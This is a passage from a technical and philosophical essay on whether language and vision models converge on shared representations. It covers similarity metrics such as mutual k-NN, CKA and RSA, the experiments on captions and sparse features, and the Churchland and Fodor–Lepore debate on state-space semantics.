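R² for the base models alone is also below 0 on HellaSwag and Wikitext, so the partial success there depends on pooling both kinds of model. It depends on the similarity score too. With calibrated RSA, R² for the newer models is −0.26 on HellaSwag and −0.07 on Wikitext, although RSA showed a clear trend among the original 19 models (0.60 and 0.69). Calibrated CKA showed little trend even among the original models, where its R² was never above 0.32.

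One possible reason that alignment follows next-token prediction more closely than reasoning is that HellaSwag and Wikitext are close to what language models trained on, as Koepke and colleagues point out. If recent models have improved at maths and logic mostly through more specialised training, there is little reason to expect this to change how they arrange captions of photographs. On this reading, the benchmarks have moved away from the ability that the hypothesis concerns, so the failure on reasoning tests is weaker evidence against it than the failure of base models on Wikitext.

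The comparison also holds the vision side fixed. If DINOv2 represents only some of what a caption describes, that limits how closely any language model can agree with it. The plateau appears for all four sizes of DINOv2, but these share one training recipe, and Koepke and colleagues leave scaling vision and language models together to future work. The short Wikipedia captions could also limit the score. Koepke and colleagues suspect this in their audio test, where short captions seem to cap alignment whichever language model is used. The plateau is therefore good evidence that better language models alone no longer raise the score on this test set, but weaker evidence that language and vision models have stopped converging.

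### Several captions for one image

Huh and colleagues' proof assumes one-to-one recording, and their test set pairs every image with one caption. But in WIT, about 25% of images have more than one caption, and about 7% of captions belong to more than one image.

Koepke and colleagues tested the effect by adding images or captions one at a time on CycleReward, a dataset with 12 generated images for each text prompt and 11 generated captions for each real photograph. With ten neighbours, the score fell from 0.119 to 0.012 as images were added and from 0.110 to 0.008 as captions were added. Scores on real Wikipedia data also fell as the images per caption, or captions per image, increased from one to five.

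Most of this comes from how the score works. Each prompt has 12 images, so a vision model that places images from the same prompt closest together fills all ten of an image's nearest-neighbour places with them. The language model has one caption per prompt, and a caption doesn't count as its own neighbour, so its ten nearest captions all belong to other prompts. The two lists have no prompts in common, so the score is 0 even if both models rank the similarity between prompts identically.

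On the same activations, CKA stayed between 0.63 and 0.66 and RSA between 0.56 and 0.59 as images were added. Koepke and colleagues therefore attribute the fall in mutual k-NN scores to a limitation of the evaluation protocol, since mutual k-NN can't distinguish misalignment from a difference in how many partners each item has. The first version of their paper had described the same fall as a reduction in alignment.

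They also propose a neighbour score that avoids the problem:

1. For each query, find its tenth nearest neighbour among the queries alone, and take its similarity as a threshold.
2. Count every item in the gallery that is at least this similar as a neighbour, however many there are.
3. Merge items that come from the same caption or image, so that a group counts once.
4. Compute the intersection over union of the two models' lists.

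The threshold stays the same as the gallery grows, so the lists get longer instead of covering a shrinking region. This score is stable when one adds partners or enlarges the gallery.

The result also makes the experiment with 15 million pairs harder to interpret. A larger gallery contains more photographs with almost interchangeable captions and more captions that fit almost the same picture, and removing exact repeats leaves these in place. Part of the fall to 0.008 could therefore have the same cause as the fall on CycleReward. The same-modality controls can't rule this out, because two vision models process the same photographs and neither has to match one item to many.

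### Is agreement on the nearest 1% local?

Koepke and colleagues base their objection to the Aristotelian hypothesis on the stable score at 1%. Gröger and colleagues based the hypothesis on ten neighbours among 1,024 items, which is about 1%. In Koepke and colleagues' measurements, agreement at this coarse scale survives at any gallery size, but agreement on much smaller neighbourhoods collapses. Gröger and colleagues' paper came first and doesn't address the objection. Their calibration doesn't settle it either, because it leaves the neighbourhood the same size.

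The two sets of measurements don't conflict, as both show significant agreement on the nearest 1% and an increase with capability among the original kinds of model. The dispute is over whether to call this agreement "local". Koepke and colleagues have the stronger case that it isn't, since the nearest 1% of 15 million images would be 150,000 images. But the coarse agreement is stable as galleries grow, so it isn't an artefact of small ones. The results for the original models fit the claim that models are converging on the same broad neighbourhoods, but the plateau among newer models doesn't.

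How much such coarse structure is worth became clearer in October 2026, in work whose co-authors include Phillip Isola, one of the researchers who proposed the Platonic hypothesis. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, accept that language and vision models share mostly coarse structure, and cite Koepke and colleagues for it. They then ask whether this is enough to match images with text when no image-caption pairs are available at all. Their method works as follows:

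1. Take a random sample of images and a random sample of captions, and sort each into 30 clusters.
2. Match image clusters to caption clusters by finding the pairing with the highest linear CKA between the cluster centres. Repeat this with 30 samples and combine the results.
3. Use the matched clusters to guess which image goes with which caption, and find the rotation that best fits these guesses, as in Procrustes.
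4. Improve the guesses with the new rotation, refit the rotation, and repeat 100 times.

They score the result by the share of candidates that end up closer to an item than its true partner does. Random matching gives 0.5 and a perfect match gives 0. The average over 21 pairs of vision and language models was 0.154. It was 0.236 when the images and captions came from different datasets and so included no true pairs. The rotation also let the language models sort CIFAR-10 photographs into their ten classes with an average accuracy of 47%, compared with 10% for guessing.

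This is strong evidence that the shared structure is real, because the method uses no correct pairs and can succeed only if the two models arrange their clusters similarly. The structure is also clearly coarse, since a score of 0.154 puts the true caption behind about 150 others in a list of 1,000. CLIP, which trained on 400 million pairs, scores 0.0006.

Schnaus and colleagues also compared 14 pairs of models or datasets from fields such as biology, chemistry and astronomy. CKA predicted how well the matching would work (a rank correlation of −0.82 with the matching score, for which lower is better), and mutual k-NN was a weaker predictor. For one pair, two kinds of measurement on the same cells, the matching worked well although mutual k-NN was only 0.04. The researchers suggest that gallery size is the reason, since their datasets differ in size by a factor of about 100 and mutual k-NN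 is sensitive to how densely the points are packed. CKA was more reliable for comparisons across datasets of different sizes, although Huh and colleagues preferred mutual k-NN.

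## Is the missing similarity noise, missing information or a real difference?

Huh and colleagues left open whether an overlap of 0.16 means that language and vision models agree strongly under a lot of noise, or that they agree poorly. A third possibility is that captions omit much of what photographs contain, so that even a perfect language model couldn't match a vision model. Each explanation makes a different prediction:

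- If the gap is noise, scores should rise with more training data, and two runs of one recipe should differ almost as much as two different models do.
- If information is missing, richer inputs should raise the scores.
- If the models organise inputs differently, the gap should remain with rich inputs, even though models of one kind agree closely with one another.

### A shared signal, weighted differently by each model

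Bangachev and colleagues describe every representation with one equation:

representation of X = A(Z ⊙ M) + η

Z is a list of zeros and ones that marks which attributes the input X has, and it is the same for every model. M contains the strength a particular model gives each attribute, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A is the model's dictionary, with one direction per attribute. The last term, η, is the error from training on limited data. On this account, the training objective can change M and A, but not Z.

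The dot product of two inputs' representations then has three parts: a signal from the attributes they share, a bias from overlap between the directions of different attributes, and noise from η. Bangachev and colleagues prove that when the bias and the noise are small, inputs with a high dot product share many attributes. Capable models should therefore give each input similar neighbours, though the exact distances can still differ because M differs between models. This would explain why neighbour overlap rose with capability in the language and vision experiments while calibrated CKA mostly did not.

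The proof doesn't quite apply to real models. It requires the number of active attributes times the largest overlap between two dictionary directions to be at most about 1. In the researchers' own dictionaries with 128 active attributes, the average overlap is around 0.02 to 0.04, so the product is at least 2.5. The requirement is for the worst case, and in practice positive and negative overlaps partly cancel, so the result is still a plausible mechanism, but not a guarantee. The shared list Z is also an assumption. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) notes that most recent methods for aligning representations and extracting concepts implicitly assume that a process like this generated the data.

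### Rare words, centring and sparse features

If error comes from limited data, it should shrink roughly in proportion to one over the square root of how often a model sees an input. Bangachev and colleagues tested this on single English words, whose frequency is easy to measure. They used six language models (two sizes each of Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2) and six text-embedding models, which are trained to give similar texts similar vectors. They moved a window of 500 words from the most common words to rarer ones and computed the overlap of ten nearest neighbours inside each window.

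Alignment between language models and embedding models fell steadily as words became rarer, almost linearly in one over the square root of word frequency. It ranged from about 0.10 to 0.35, compared with 0.02 by chance. The same trend appeared when the comparison was limited to words that are a single token in every model, or to one part of speech. The trend was somewhat weaker between two language models or two embedding models.

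The same straight line suggests that a shortage of data explains little of the gap. Zero on the horizontal axis stands for unlimited data, and the most common words lie about 25 units from it. The fitted slopes are all smaller than 0.001 per unit, so extending the line to zero would add at most about 0.025 to the overlap. Even then, fewer than four of ten neighbours would match. Other kinds of noise, such as the effect of random starting weights, may not depend on word frequency, so this test can't measure them.

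The second test concerned distortions that a model applies to all its inputs. Bangachev and colleagues subtracted each model's average vector and rescaled the results to length 1. This raised neighbour overlap for every pair among 30 representations from language, text-embedding, image and image-text models of up to 4 billion parameters. Subtracting the average doesn't change the distances between inputs, so the gain comes from the rescaling, which makes neighbours depend only on the direction in which an input departs from the average, not how far. On the captioned photographs of the COCO dataset, the largest gain was about 0.06, so this correction removes only a small part of the gap.

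Sparse features made a larger difference. The researchers compared the features from their sparse autoencoders, one per model, instead of the original, dense vectors:

| COCO, ten neighbours among 1,000 inputs | Lowest overlap of any pair | Highest overlap of any pair |
|---|---|---|
| Dense vectors | 0.07 | 0.86 |
| Sparse features | 0.25 | 0.82 |

The largest gain for a single pair was about 0.24. Most gains were between models of different modalities, and the few losses were mainly between models of the same modality. Masked autoencoders had unusually low overlap with other models on dense vectors, as in Huh and colleagues' data, but this gap mostly disappeared with sparse features.

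An autoencoder receives only one model's vectors, so the extra agreement with another model must already have been present in the dense vectors, under a different weighting. This is evidence that part of the gap, including part of the gap between masked autoencoders and other image models, reflects how strongly models express the same attributes rather than which attributes they represent. The choice of features also contributes, because the researchers discarded the broadest ones, those active on more than 10% of inputs.

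The result also depends on the size of the neighbourhood. Bangachev and colleagues report that sparse features consistently lowered the overlap among 100 neighbours. At least one pair must be an exception, because the lowest value on their plots rises from 0.18 to 0.33, but the gain from sparse features doesn't generally carry over to larger neighbourhoods.

Another analysis related the alignment of all 435 pairs to the models' properties. Alignment was higher when the less-trained model of a pair had seen more text or more images, as the noise explanation predicts. But the amount of training data is correlated with model size and release date, so the analysis can't isolate its effect. The researchers list the training objective among the properties, but the variables they fitted record only whether the inputs were text, images or one of each, so the analysis doesn't show how much the objective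 matters.

### Do longer captions close the gap?

A caption such as "Lighthouse on Schiermonnikoog" omits the weather, the colours and the camera angle, all of which may affect a vision model's representation. Koepke and colleagues tested whether such omissions limit the scores. They had Gemini describe each photograph in ImageNet's validation set at several lengths, from one sentence to more than 1,000 words, and compared DINOv2 with 12 language models at each length. They searched for the best layers for each pair of models and calibrated the scores by shuffling.

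Longer captions raised the scores, but the gain stopped at 100 to 250 words. The pattern was the same for the 1,024 Wikipedia images, where RSA between language and vision models rose from 0.48 with short captions to 0.64 with long ones, and CKA from 0.66 to 0.82, with little gain after about 250 words. Two language models given the same captions had an RSA of 0.92 to 0.99 at every length. Longer captions closed roughly a third of the gap between the language-vision RSA and that level.

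The original Wikipedia captions did worse than any of Gemini's captions. They also lowered the agreement between language models, to 0.75 for one pair from different families. Part of the shortfall in the original language-vision experiment, and in Gröger and colleagues' rerun, therefore comes from the text rather than the models.

Koepke and colleagues conclude that the remaining gap is "organizational", meaning that both kinds of model represent fine detail consistently but arrange it differently. The plateau is good evidence that the gap isn't just due to short captions, but weaker evidence that the text contains everything relevant. A 1,000-word description may repeat a 250-word one in more detail and still omit visual properties that DINOv2 uses, such as the exact texture of fur. The researchers also averaged each language model's vectors over all tokens, so a detail in one sentence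 contributes little to the average for a long text.

The high agreement between language models doesn't settle this either. Two language models given the same caption lack the same information about the photograph, so their representations can match perfectly however much the caption omits. A better check would give one language model two independently written captions of each photograph and compare the resulting representations. For future work, Koepke and colleagues also suggest testing whether an image model can reconstruct a photograph from its description alone.

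### How high can a score go?

The gap looks different depending on which score it is measured in. Koepke and colleagues express each language-vision score on ImageNet as a share of the score that two vision models reach on the same photographs:

| Score | Language-vision score as a share of the vision-vision score |
|---|---|
| CKA | 83–92% |
| RSA within each class | 77–85% |
| RSA between class averages | 84% (0.79 against 0.94 for the weakest vision pair) |
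| RSA over all photographs | 51–58% |

CKA's share is high because it gives more weight to the largest directions. The differences among the three RSA rows are harder to explain. Koepke and colleagues write that the gap is largest where the structure is finest, but the finest structure in the table, the ordering of photographs within a class, reaches a higher share than the overall ordering.

The overall score contains almost no comparisons within a class, because with 15 photographs from each of 1,000 classes, only about one pair in a thousand comes from a single class. Since the class averages match fairly well too, much of the disagreement must concern how individual photographs relate to photographs of other classes. For example, a photograph of a dog on a sofa might be close to photographs of furniture in one model but not in the other. The shares also have different denominators, so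 if two vision models agree only moderately on the order within a class, a language model can reach 80% of their score with a modest score.

The word "ceiling" has a narrower meaning in neuroscience. A person's brain response to a photograph varies from one viewing to the next, so even a perfect model of the brain can't predict a single recording exactly. Researchers therefore show each photograph repeatedly and measure how well the recordings agree. If each recording is the true response plus independent noise, and two recordings correlate at r, then a model's correlation with one recording can be at most √r, which is called the noise ceiling. With r = 0.64 the ceiling is 0.8, and a model that scores 0.6 reaches 75% of it.

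A trained network has no such noise, because the same input always produces the same activations (once dropout is off). The closest counterpart is the randomness of training, which we can measure by retraining with the same recipe and a different seed. The vision-vision scores of Koepke and colleagues measure something else, because two vision models can differ for reasons other than chance. Both vision models also receive the same pixels, which gives them an advantage that a language model lacks.

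The choice of ceiling changes the verdict. For DINOv2 and a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA, RSA over a sample of 5,000 photographs is 0.55:

| Reference | RSA of the reference pair | 0.55 as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical representations | 1 | 55% |
| Two vision models of one family | 0.95 | 58% |
| DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 | 0.82 | 67% |

The published range of 51–58% thus seems to use a ceiling near the highest available. DINOv2 and DINOv3 come from the same line of work, so even 0.82 may be high for two vision models with different objectives. A pair such as DINOv2 and a masked autoencoder could score lower, and the language model would then look closer to the ceiling even though its representation hadn't changed.

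Neighbour overlap has a lower ceiling than RSA. On ImageNet with one photograph per class, two vision models share 48% to 68% of their ten nearest neighbours, and Koepke and colleagues found almost the same range on the Wikipedia images. The best language-vision overlap, 16%, is about a quarter to a third of what two vision models reach. The gap is much smaller than a comparison with a perfect score suggests, but it is still large. With twenty photographs per class, the vision-vision range rises to 73–82%, because most of an image's ten nearest neighbours then come from its own class in every model. A ceiling measured on one test set therefore doesn't transfer to another.

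### Agreement in the first three directions

To find out where language and vision models agree, Koepke and colleagues simplified both representations step by step:

1. Find each model's principal directions on the 5,000 photographs and their 500-word captions.
2. Keep only the top j directions of each model and discard the rest.
3. Compute RSA between the two simplified representations.
4. Repeat for larger and larger j until nothing is left out.

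RSA between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA peaked at 0.75 with three directions and fell to 0.55 as the rest were added. Those three directions contain 27% and 31% of the variance in the two models but get 80% of the weight in CKA, so CKA fell by only 0.01 from its peak. Since CKA barely changes when the other 70% or so of each model's variance is added, it can't show whether the models agree on that part.

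OpenLLaMA's result was typical. Running the procedure for all 12 language models, on both individual photographs and class averages, gave a peak at three directions in 23 of the 24 cases. From the peak to the end, RSA fell by 0.10 to 0.25 for individual photographs and by 0.05 to 0.08 for class averages.

Koepke and colleagues argue that the disagreement in the remaining directions isn't noise, because each simplified representation keeps getting closer to its own full version as they add directions. This argument fails. The same would happen if the added directions were pure noise, because any representation matches itself once all its directions are included.

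Their comparison within each modality is much stronger evidence. RSA fell from its peak by only 0.02 between two vision models and by 0.003 between two language models. If the lower directions contained mostly noise specific to each model, adding them would have lowered these scores much more. So the lower directions hold structure that other models of the same modality reproduce. But the paired models had similar training recipes, so the test doesn't show that models of the same modality trained on different objectives would reproduce it.

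The heading for this result, that cross-modal agreement "lives in the top three eigenmodes", is too strong. Three directions can't contain much of what distinguishes photographs within each of 1,000 classes, yet cross-modal agreement on the ordering within classes reaches 77–85% of the vision-vision score. A fall in RSA means that the added directions agree less than the first three do, but they may still agree to some extent.

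### Telling the explanations apart when only the objective differs

Two models that train on the same text avoid the problem of captions, but they can still differ for all three reasons. Even a small change of objective can cause a real difference. In Huh and colleagues' proof, the best solution has dot products that equal pointwise mutual information up to a constant. Bangachev and colleagues note that this solution is no longer the best if the model, like CLIP, also learns its temperature, a factor that scales the dot products. Two contrastive models that differ only in whether the temperature is fixed could therefore learn different representations even with unlimited data.

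Noise is the easiest explanation to test, because researchers can train each objective with several seeds. Suppose each run's similarity matrix is the sum of a part common to all runs with that objective and an unrelated part specific to the run. The CKA between two objectives is then the CKA between their common parts multiplied by √(c₁c₂), where c₁ is the CKA between two runs of the first objective and c₂ is the CKA between two runs of the second. In the biomedical experiment, the CKA was 0.44 between objectives and 0.50 between two masked-prediction runs. If two runs with the next-token stage also had a CKA of 0.50, the common parts would have a CKA of 0.44/0.50, or 0.88. Most of the gap between 0.44 and 1 would then come from variation between runs.

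Averaging would test that reading. Similarity matrices from different runs refer to the same inputs, so researchers can average them without matching neurons, and the parts specific to each run shrink. If single runs with the same objective have a CKA of 0.50, the averages of two sets of ten such runs should have a CKA of about 0.91. If the objectives differ as much as the estimate of 0.88 implies, averages from different objectives should reach only about 0.80. The test would need debiased CKA, so that the diagonal doesn't count as shared signal.

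Here the missing information is the later words, which a next-token model doesn't receive. Comparing it with a masked model at the last token would remove this difference, because both have then received the whole text. If their similarity is higher there than at earlier tokens, the missing words caused part of the gap.

One model's activations may also lack information that the other's contain. To check, researchers could fit a linear map from one model's activations to the other's on half of the inputs and test its predictions on the other half. The test needs new inputs because a linear map from a wide layer can fit the first half closely even if the models share little information. If the predictions are about as good as those between two runs with the same objective, both models contain the information but arrange it differently. If the linear map predicts less well, the information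 may still be present in a form that only a more flexible map can extract.

The clearest case so far of a difference that isn't noise is in the lowest eight layers of the biomedical models, where the objective affected similarity far more than the seed did. We still don't know whether the next-token stage changed which information those layers keep or only how they arrange it, because CKA would fall in either case.

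## Can a degree of similarity ever show that two networks represent the same thing?

Two networks with a perfect similarity score arrange the test inputs in the same way. Philosophers were already arguing in the 1990s about whether such networks also represent the same thing. Paul Churchland held that networks share concepts when the points in their activation spaces have the same arrangement. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore replied that we can't compare positions in two spaces until we know that the spaces have the same axes, and that knowing this already requires a notion of sameness of meaning.

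### Positions and axes

Churchland's theory, which Fodor and Lepore call state-space semantics, treats a pattern of activation as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. In the early version, each axis stands for a property (Townsend, 2023, *Representation in Neural Networks*). In a space for colours, an axis might measure the light in one range of wavelengths. A pattern's meaning depends on its position along the axes, and patterns that lie close together have similar meanings. The theory has some support from psychology, because it explains why people largely agree on which things are alike and why they recognise a word faster just after a related one (Laakso and Cottrell, 1998, *How Can I Know What You Think?*).

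Fodor and Lepore objected in their 1992 book *Holism* that two concepts can have similar positions only if they are in the same space, and that two spaces are the same only if their axes stand for the same properties. We would therefore have to know that the axes match in meaning before we could compare two people's concepts.

*All at Sea in Semantic Space* (Fodor and Lepore, 1999) expands on this. Suppose that one person thinks Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara and another has never heard of Guadalajara. The first person's concept of Nebraska has a position on an axis that the second person's space lacks. The theory doesn't define closeness between points in spaces with different axes, so it gives no measure of how similar the two concepts are. *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* discusses this difficulty, which became known as the collateral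 information problem. People who share all their axes can still weight them differently. Two people may both have an axis for how well read someone is, but one may think it matters only for judging philosophers and the other only for judging engineers.

### The colour experiment

Laakso and Cottrell proposed that points in two spaces represent the same thing if each has the same distances to the other points in its own space, so there is no need to compare axes. One can check this without knowing what any neuron represents, even if the networks have different numbers of neurons.

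They tested the idea on networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The data for each sample were measurements of its spectrum between 400 and 700 nanometres. To imitate species with different senses, they encoded the samples in four ways:

- The "real" encoding used twelve of the measurements, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
- The binary encoding wrote each of the twelve as an eight-digit binary number, which gives 96 inputs.
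- The Gaussian encoding spread each measurement over five inputs as a bell-shaped bump.
- The sequential encoding gave only the sample's number in the list, from 001 to 627, with one input per digit.

For each encoding, Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks from different random starting weights, each with a single hidden layer of three neurons. They calculated the Euclidean distance between the hidden activations for every pair of samples and correlated one network's distances with another's. This is RSA with an ordinary correlation instead of a rank correlation. *Representational Similarity Analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008), which brought the method to neuroscience, lists Laakso and Cottrell's work among the related approaches.

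A second experiment varied the size of the hidden layer from one to ten neurons. It used the sequential encoding and a real encoding with all 61 measurements. Networks with one or two hidden neurons failed to learn the task, so the results cover networks with three to ten.

| What they compared | Correlation of distances |
|---|---|
| Three hidden neurons, same encoding, different starting weights | Above 0.87 |
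| Three hidden neurons, real, binary and Gaussian encodings with one another | Above 0.8 |
| Three to ten hidden neurons, same encoding | 0.93 on average |
| Real with sequential encoding, second experiment | About 0.3 |
| Hidden layer with the network's own inputs, second experiment | 0.23 (real), 0.33 (sequential) |

Laakso and Cottrell published a longer account in 2000. Townsend later repeated their experiments and obtained similar results.

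The results are strong evidence that the number of neurons and the starting weights matter little for this task. The low correlations with the inputs show that the networks didn't simply copy the arrangement of their inputs. The evidence about different senses is much weaker, because three of the four encodings rewrite the same twelve numbers, and the distances between the encoded inputs were already correlated at about 0.6 or more before training. Only the sequential encoding is really different, and the correlation between networks trained on it and on the real encoding fell to about 0.3 in the second experiment. Laakso and Cottrell suspect that shorter training caused the fall. Even so, their conclusion that individuals with different "sensory organs" may represent the world similarly rests mostly on encodings that weren't very different.

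The shared labels could also account for much of the agreement, just as the split between animals and vehicles could produce most of an RSA score. Suppose five colours are equally common, distances within a colour are practically 0, and distances between colours average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.25. Two networks' distances will then have an overall correlation of about 0.76, even if their distances between colours are unrelated.

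Townsend found this pattern in networks that he trained to recognise people in photographs. Among networks with 5 to 25 hidden neurons, the average correlation over all photographs was 0.83 on one collection of faces and 0.74 on another. When he reduced each person to the average of their photographs and compared only the distances between these averages, the correlation was 0.07 on both. The networks all grouped photographs of the same person together but differed in which people they placed close to each other. With 80 hidden neurons, the correlation for the distances between averages rose to 0.81 and 0.82, so this difference isn't inevitable. But it is a problem for Churchland's view that these distances show how a network relates its categories.

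### Churchland's revision

Churchland adopted Laakso and Cottrell's method in 1998 and called it "a decisive answer to Fodor and Lepore's challenge". By then he had given up the idea that each axis has a meaning. He now held that a point's content depends on its position relative to the other points with content and on its causal relations to features of the environment.

He pictured the arrangement as a solid body. Take a network that sorts faces into four families, mark the average point for each family and join the four points with lines. A second network may place the body elsewhere and turn it another way, but if the shape is the same, the two networks organise the families alike. Churchland also proposed a score for the match, in which AB is the length of an edge in one network and A′B′ is the length of the same edge in the other:

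similarity = 1 − average of |AB − A′B′| / (AB + A′B′).

The formula depends on scale. If one body is an exact copy of the other at twice the size, every term in the average is 1/3 and the similarity is 0.67, even though the correlation of the distances is 1. Townsend compared the two methods, found that they can disagree, and preferred the correlation.

Fodor and Lepore were not persuaded. Each axis in Laakso and Cottrell's spaces is a neuron, and a position on it is that neuron's level of activity. Fodor and Lepore thought the fact that two creatures with different numbers of neurons can be in similar states was the same kind of fact as that vacuum tubes and transistors can both be amplifiers. In their view, it has nothing in particular to do with meaning, so it doesn't answer their question of how people with different beliefs can have similar concepts.

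They are right that the colour experiment doesn't address that question. All the networks learned the same five labels from the same samples, so they didn't differ in the way two people do when only one of them knows about Guadalajara. Modern comparisons between language models and vision models come closer to what they asked for, because the two kinds of model learn from different data and each learns things the other doesn't.

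Their other argument is against Churchland's suggestion that a small space can be contained in a larger one with its points unchanged. Suppose one person thinks of rocks only in terms of hardness, colour and weight. Another uses those three axes plus one for how animate things are, and believes that rocks are more animate than turtles. The two concepts of a rock agree on every shared axis, but it would be odd to call them similar.

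This works against the comparison of shared axes, but much less well against the comparison of distances. If the second person believes that rocks are very animate, the distances from rocks to turtles and to pebbles or cushions all change, and the correlation falls. How far it falls depends on how much animacy varies compared with the other axes, and on how many of the tested items differ in animacy. The distances depend on the weights of the axes, so the disagreement about weights remains.

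### Similar in what respect?

In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that calling two things similar means nothing until we say in what respect. If any set of things counts as a property, every two things share the same number of properties. In a world of n things, 2ⁿ⁻² sets contain any given pair, so in a world of three things every pair shares two properties. Some things are more alike than others only because we count some properties and ignore the rest, and which ones we count depends on our purpose. In Goodman's example of luggage at an airport, a bystander may notice the shape and colour of the bags, the pilot cares about their weight, and a passenger cares about who owns them.

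Fodor and Lepore use the same idea. Identical things are identical in every way, but similar things are always similar in some respect, and it can matter which respect that is.

Similarity scores are still meaningful under Goodman's argument, because each score's formula specifies the respect in which it compares networks. An RSA of 0.9 means that two networks put the distances among certain inputs in nearly the same order. But the argument does apply to concluding from this score that the networks represent the same thing. Euclidean distance gives more weight to neurons whose activity varies more, and the network's later layers may not rely on those neurons in the same proportion. In the earlier example of two models with duplicated neurons, CKA was 0.20 even though each model's activations determined the other's exactly. Whether those models count as different depends on whether the number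 of copies of a neuron is a respect that matters.

The computer scientist Shimon Edelman argued in 1998 that representation is representation of similarities. On this view, a visual system represents an object by comparing its shape with a set of reference shapes it already knows, so it doesn't need an internal copy of the shape. For instance, it might represent a zebra as very close to a horse, fairly close to a cow and far from a car. A good representation keeps similar shapes close together and different shapes apart.

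Laakso and Cottrell's test compares two networks with each other, while Edelman's standard adds the requirement that a system match the world. Two networks could match each other perfectly because both make the same error, such as representing whales as more similar to sharks than to cows in every way. By Edelman's standard, both would misrepresent the animals.

Edelman's theory only partly answers Goodman, because the world contains many similarities and something must determine which ones the system should preserve. Edelman shows that comparisons with reference shapes can produce several kinds of similarity, from smooth distances to counts of shared and distinct features, so the comparisons alone don't determine which kind is right. In some tasks the choice is fairly clear. Townsend's colour networks arranged colours in ways that matched human judgements, whereas the arrangements in his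 face networks sometimes reflected artificial relations rather than what people would call a resemblance.

### Matching structure with different content

The two sides disagree about whether two networks could have exactly the same arrangement and still represent different things. They could, at least on a limited set of inputs. In a made-up case where each network has one neuron, network A's neuron responds to an animal's weight and network B's to its lifespan.

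| | Mouse | Cat | Horse | Elephant | Parrot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A (weight) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Network B (lifespan) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

On the first four animals, every distance is the same in both networks, so every score reaches its maximum. If we add the parrot, which is light but long-lived, the correlation between the two lists of distances drops from 1 to 0. Testing thousands of mammals wouldn't help if weight and lifespan went together in all of them. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues make a related argument that contradictory findings about vision in brains and networks could arise because researchers infer the wrong mechanism from RSA.

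Churchland's side can reasonably reply that a wider range of inputs should expose other differences, just as the parrot exposed this one. If two networks still match on every input anyone can think of, including ones chosen to separate weight from lifespan, it is hard to see what difference in content would remain. Rich arrangements are also harder to match by accident. Four evenly spaced points match themselves both forwards and backwards, but an irregular arrangement of many points usually matches itself in only one way. This is why Schnaus and colleagues could match images to captions without being given any correct pairs. Their method did much better than chance, so the arrangement alone contains a good deal of information about which point belongs to which input.

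Fodor and Lepore can respond that the scores don't rely on the arrangement of points alone. Laakso and Cottrell label each activation with the sample that caused it, and every score in common use pairs the inputs in the same way. Churchland's theory also includes causal relations. Fodor and Lepore ask why, if the concept of red gets its content from its causal relation to red things, the concept of a dog shouldn't get its content directly from dogs. The arrangement of points would then play no part in determining what anything means.

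I think this reply proves less than it seems to.

A photograph of a dog also shows an animal, a brown object and perhaps a family pet, so knowing that the dog caused the network's activity doesn't determine which of these the network represents. The distances between representations give some evidence, because a network that places the photograph near cats and horses is treating it differently from one that places it near brown sofas. Pairing the inputs establishes what both networks are responding to, and the distances show what each network treats as alike. Neither rules out a property that goes along with the intended one in all the test inputs, as lifespan did with weight.

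### Degrees and thresholds

Even if the respects in which they are compared are fixed and the test inputs are varied enough, two networks will almost never match exactly, so the claim that they share a representation has to tolerate some mismatch. Fodor and Lepore doubt that any degree of similarity can substitute for sameness. We explain what people do by what they want and believe, and these explanations need the contents to match exactly. Someone who wants a diamond won't be satisfied with a convincing imitation. A large part of a mind's purpose is to tell apart things that may look much alike, such as a landscape with a tiger in it and the same landscape without one.

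Two networks can be similar in the respect that a score measures and differ in another that a task depends on. Ding and colleagues removed most of the principal components from a BERT layer. By CKA, the reduced layer was still as close to the original as the same layer from a second training run, but a classifier that used it did much worse.

If concept A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C, but similarity doesn't carry over in this way. Fodor and Lepore give the example that cats are like leopards because both are felines, and leopards are like explosions because both are dangerous, but cats aren't like explosions. Similarity scores can fail in the same way. If the distances in networks A and B correlate at 0.8, and so do those in B and C, the correlation between A and C can be as low as 2 × 0.8² − 1, or 0.28. If a correlation of 0.8 counted as sharing a representation,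 A would share one with B and B with C, but A might not share one with C. With 0.95 for both pairs, the correlation between A and C can't fall below 0.805. To show that a group of models has converged on a single representation, researchers therefore need to compare every pair, or compare every model with a common reference and require very high scores.

The best argument for accepting degrees of similarity is that people communicate without sharing exactly the same concepts. No two people have all the same beliefs about Nebraska, yet they usually understand each other when they talk about it. Misunderstandings become more common as their beliefs diverge, but there is no single point where they stop sharing the concept. Fodor and Lepore concede that nobody has a workable account of sameness of content, so their demand for it gives us no way to sort pairs of networks into those that share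 a representation and those that don't. If only an exact match counted, even two runs of the same training recipe would not share a representation.

A similarity threshold makes sense once we specify what the similarity is for. Coarse agreement is enough to match many photographs with roughly the right captions, but not to tell two similar lighthouses apart. The purpose also determines which inputs belong in the test. If one network can distinguish landscapes with tigers from landscapes without them, a high similarity score on thousands of other photographs is weak evidence that a second network can too.

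## What score would count as sharing a representation?

People who say that two models share a representation can mean anything from "more alike than chance" to "identical apart from a rotation". These standards require different evidence, and a score that meets one can fall far short of another.

### Above chance, or as close as two runs of one recipe

A score above chance shows only that two representations are related. Studies that test many pairs will also find some above chance by luck. At a 5% significance level, about ten of 204 unrelated pairs would pass the test. Gröger and colleagues therefore correct for the number of pairs. They also advise reporting the p-value next to the calibrated score, because the p-value measures the evidence against chance and the calibrated score measures how far the similarity exceeds it.

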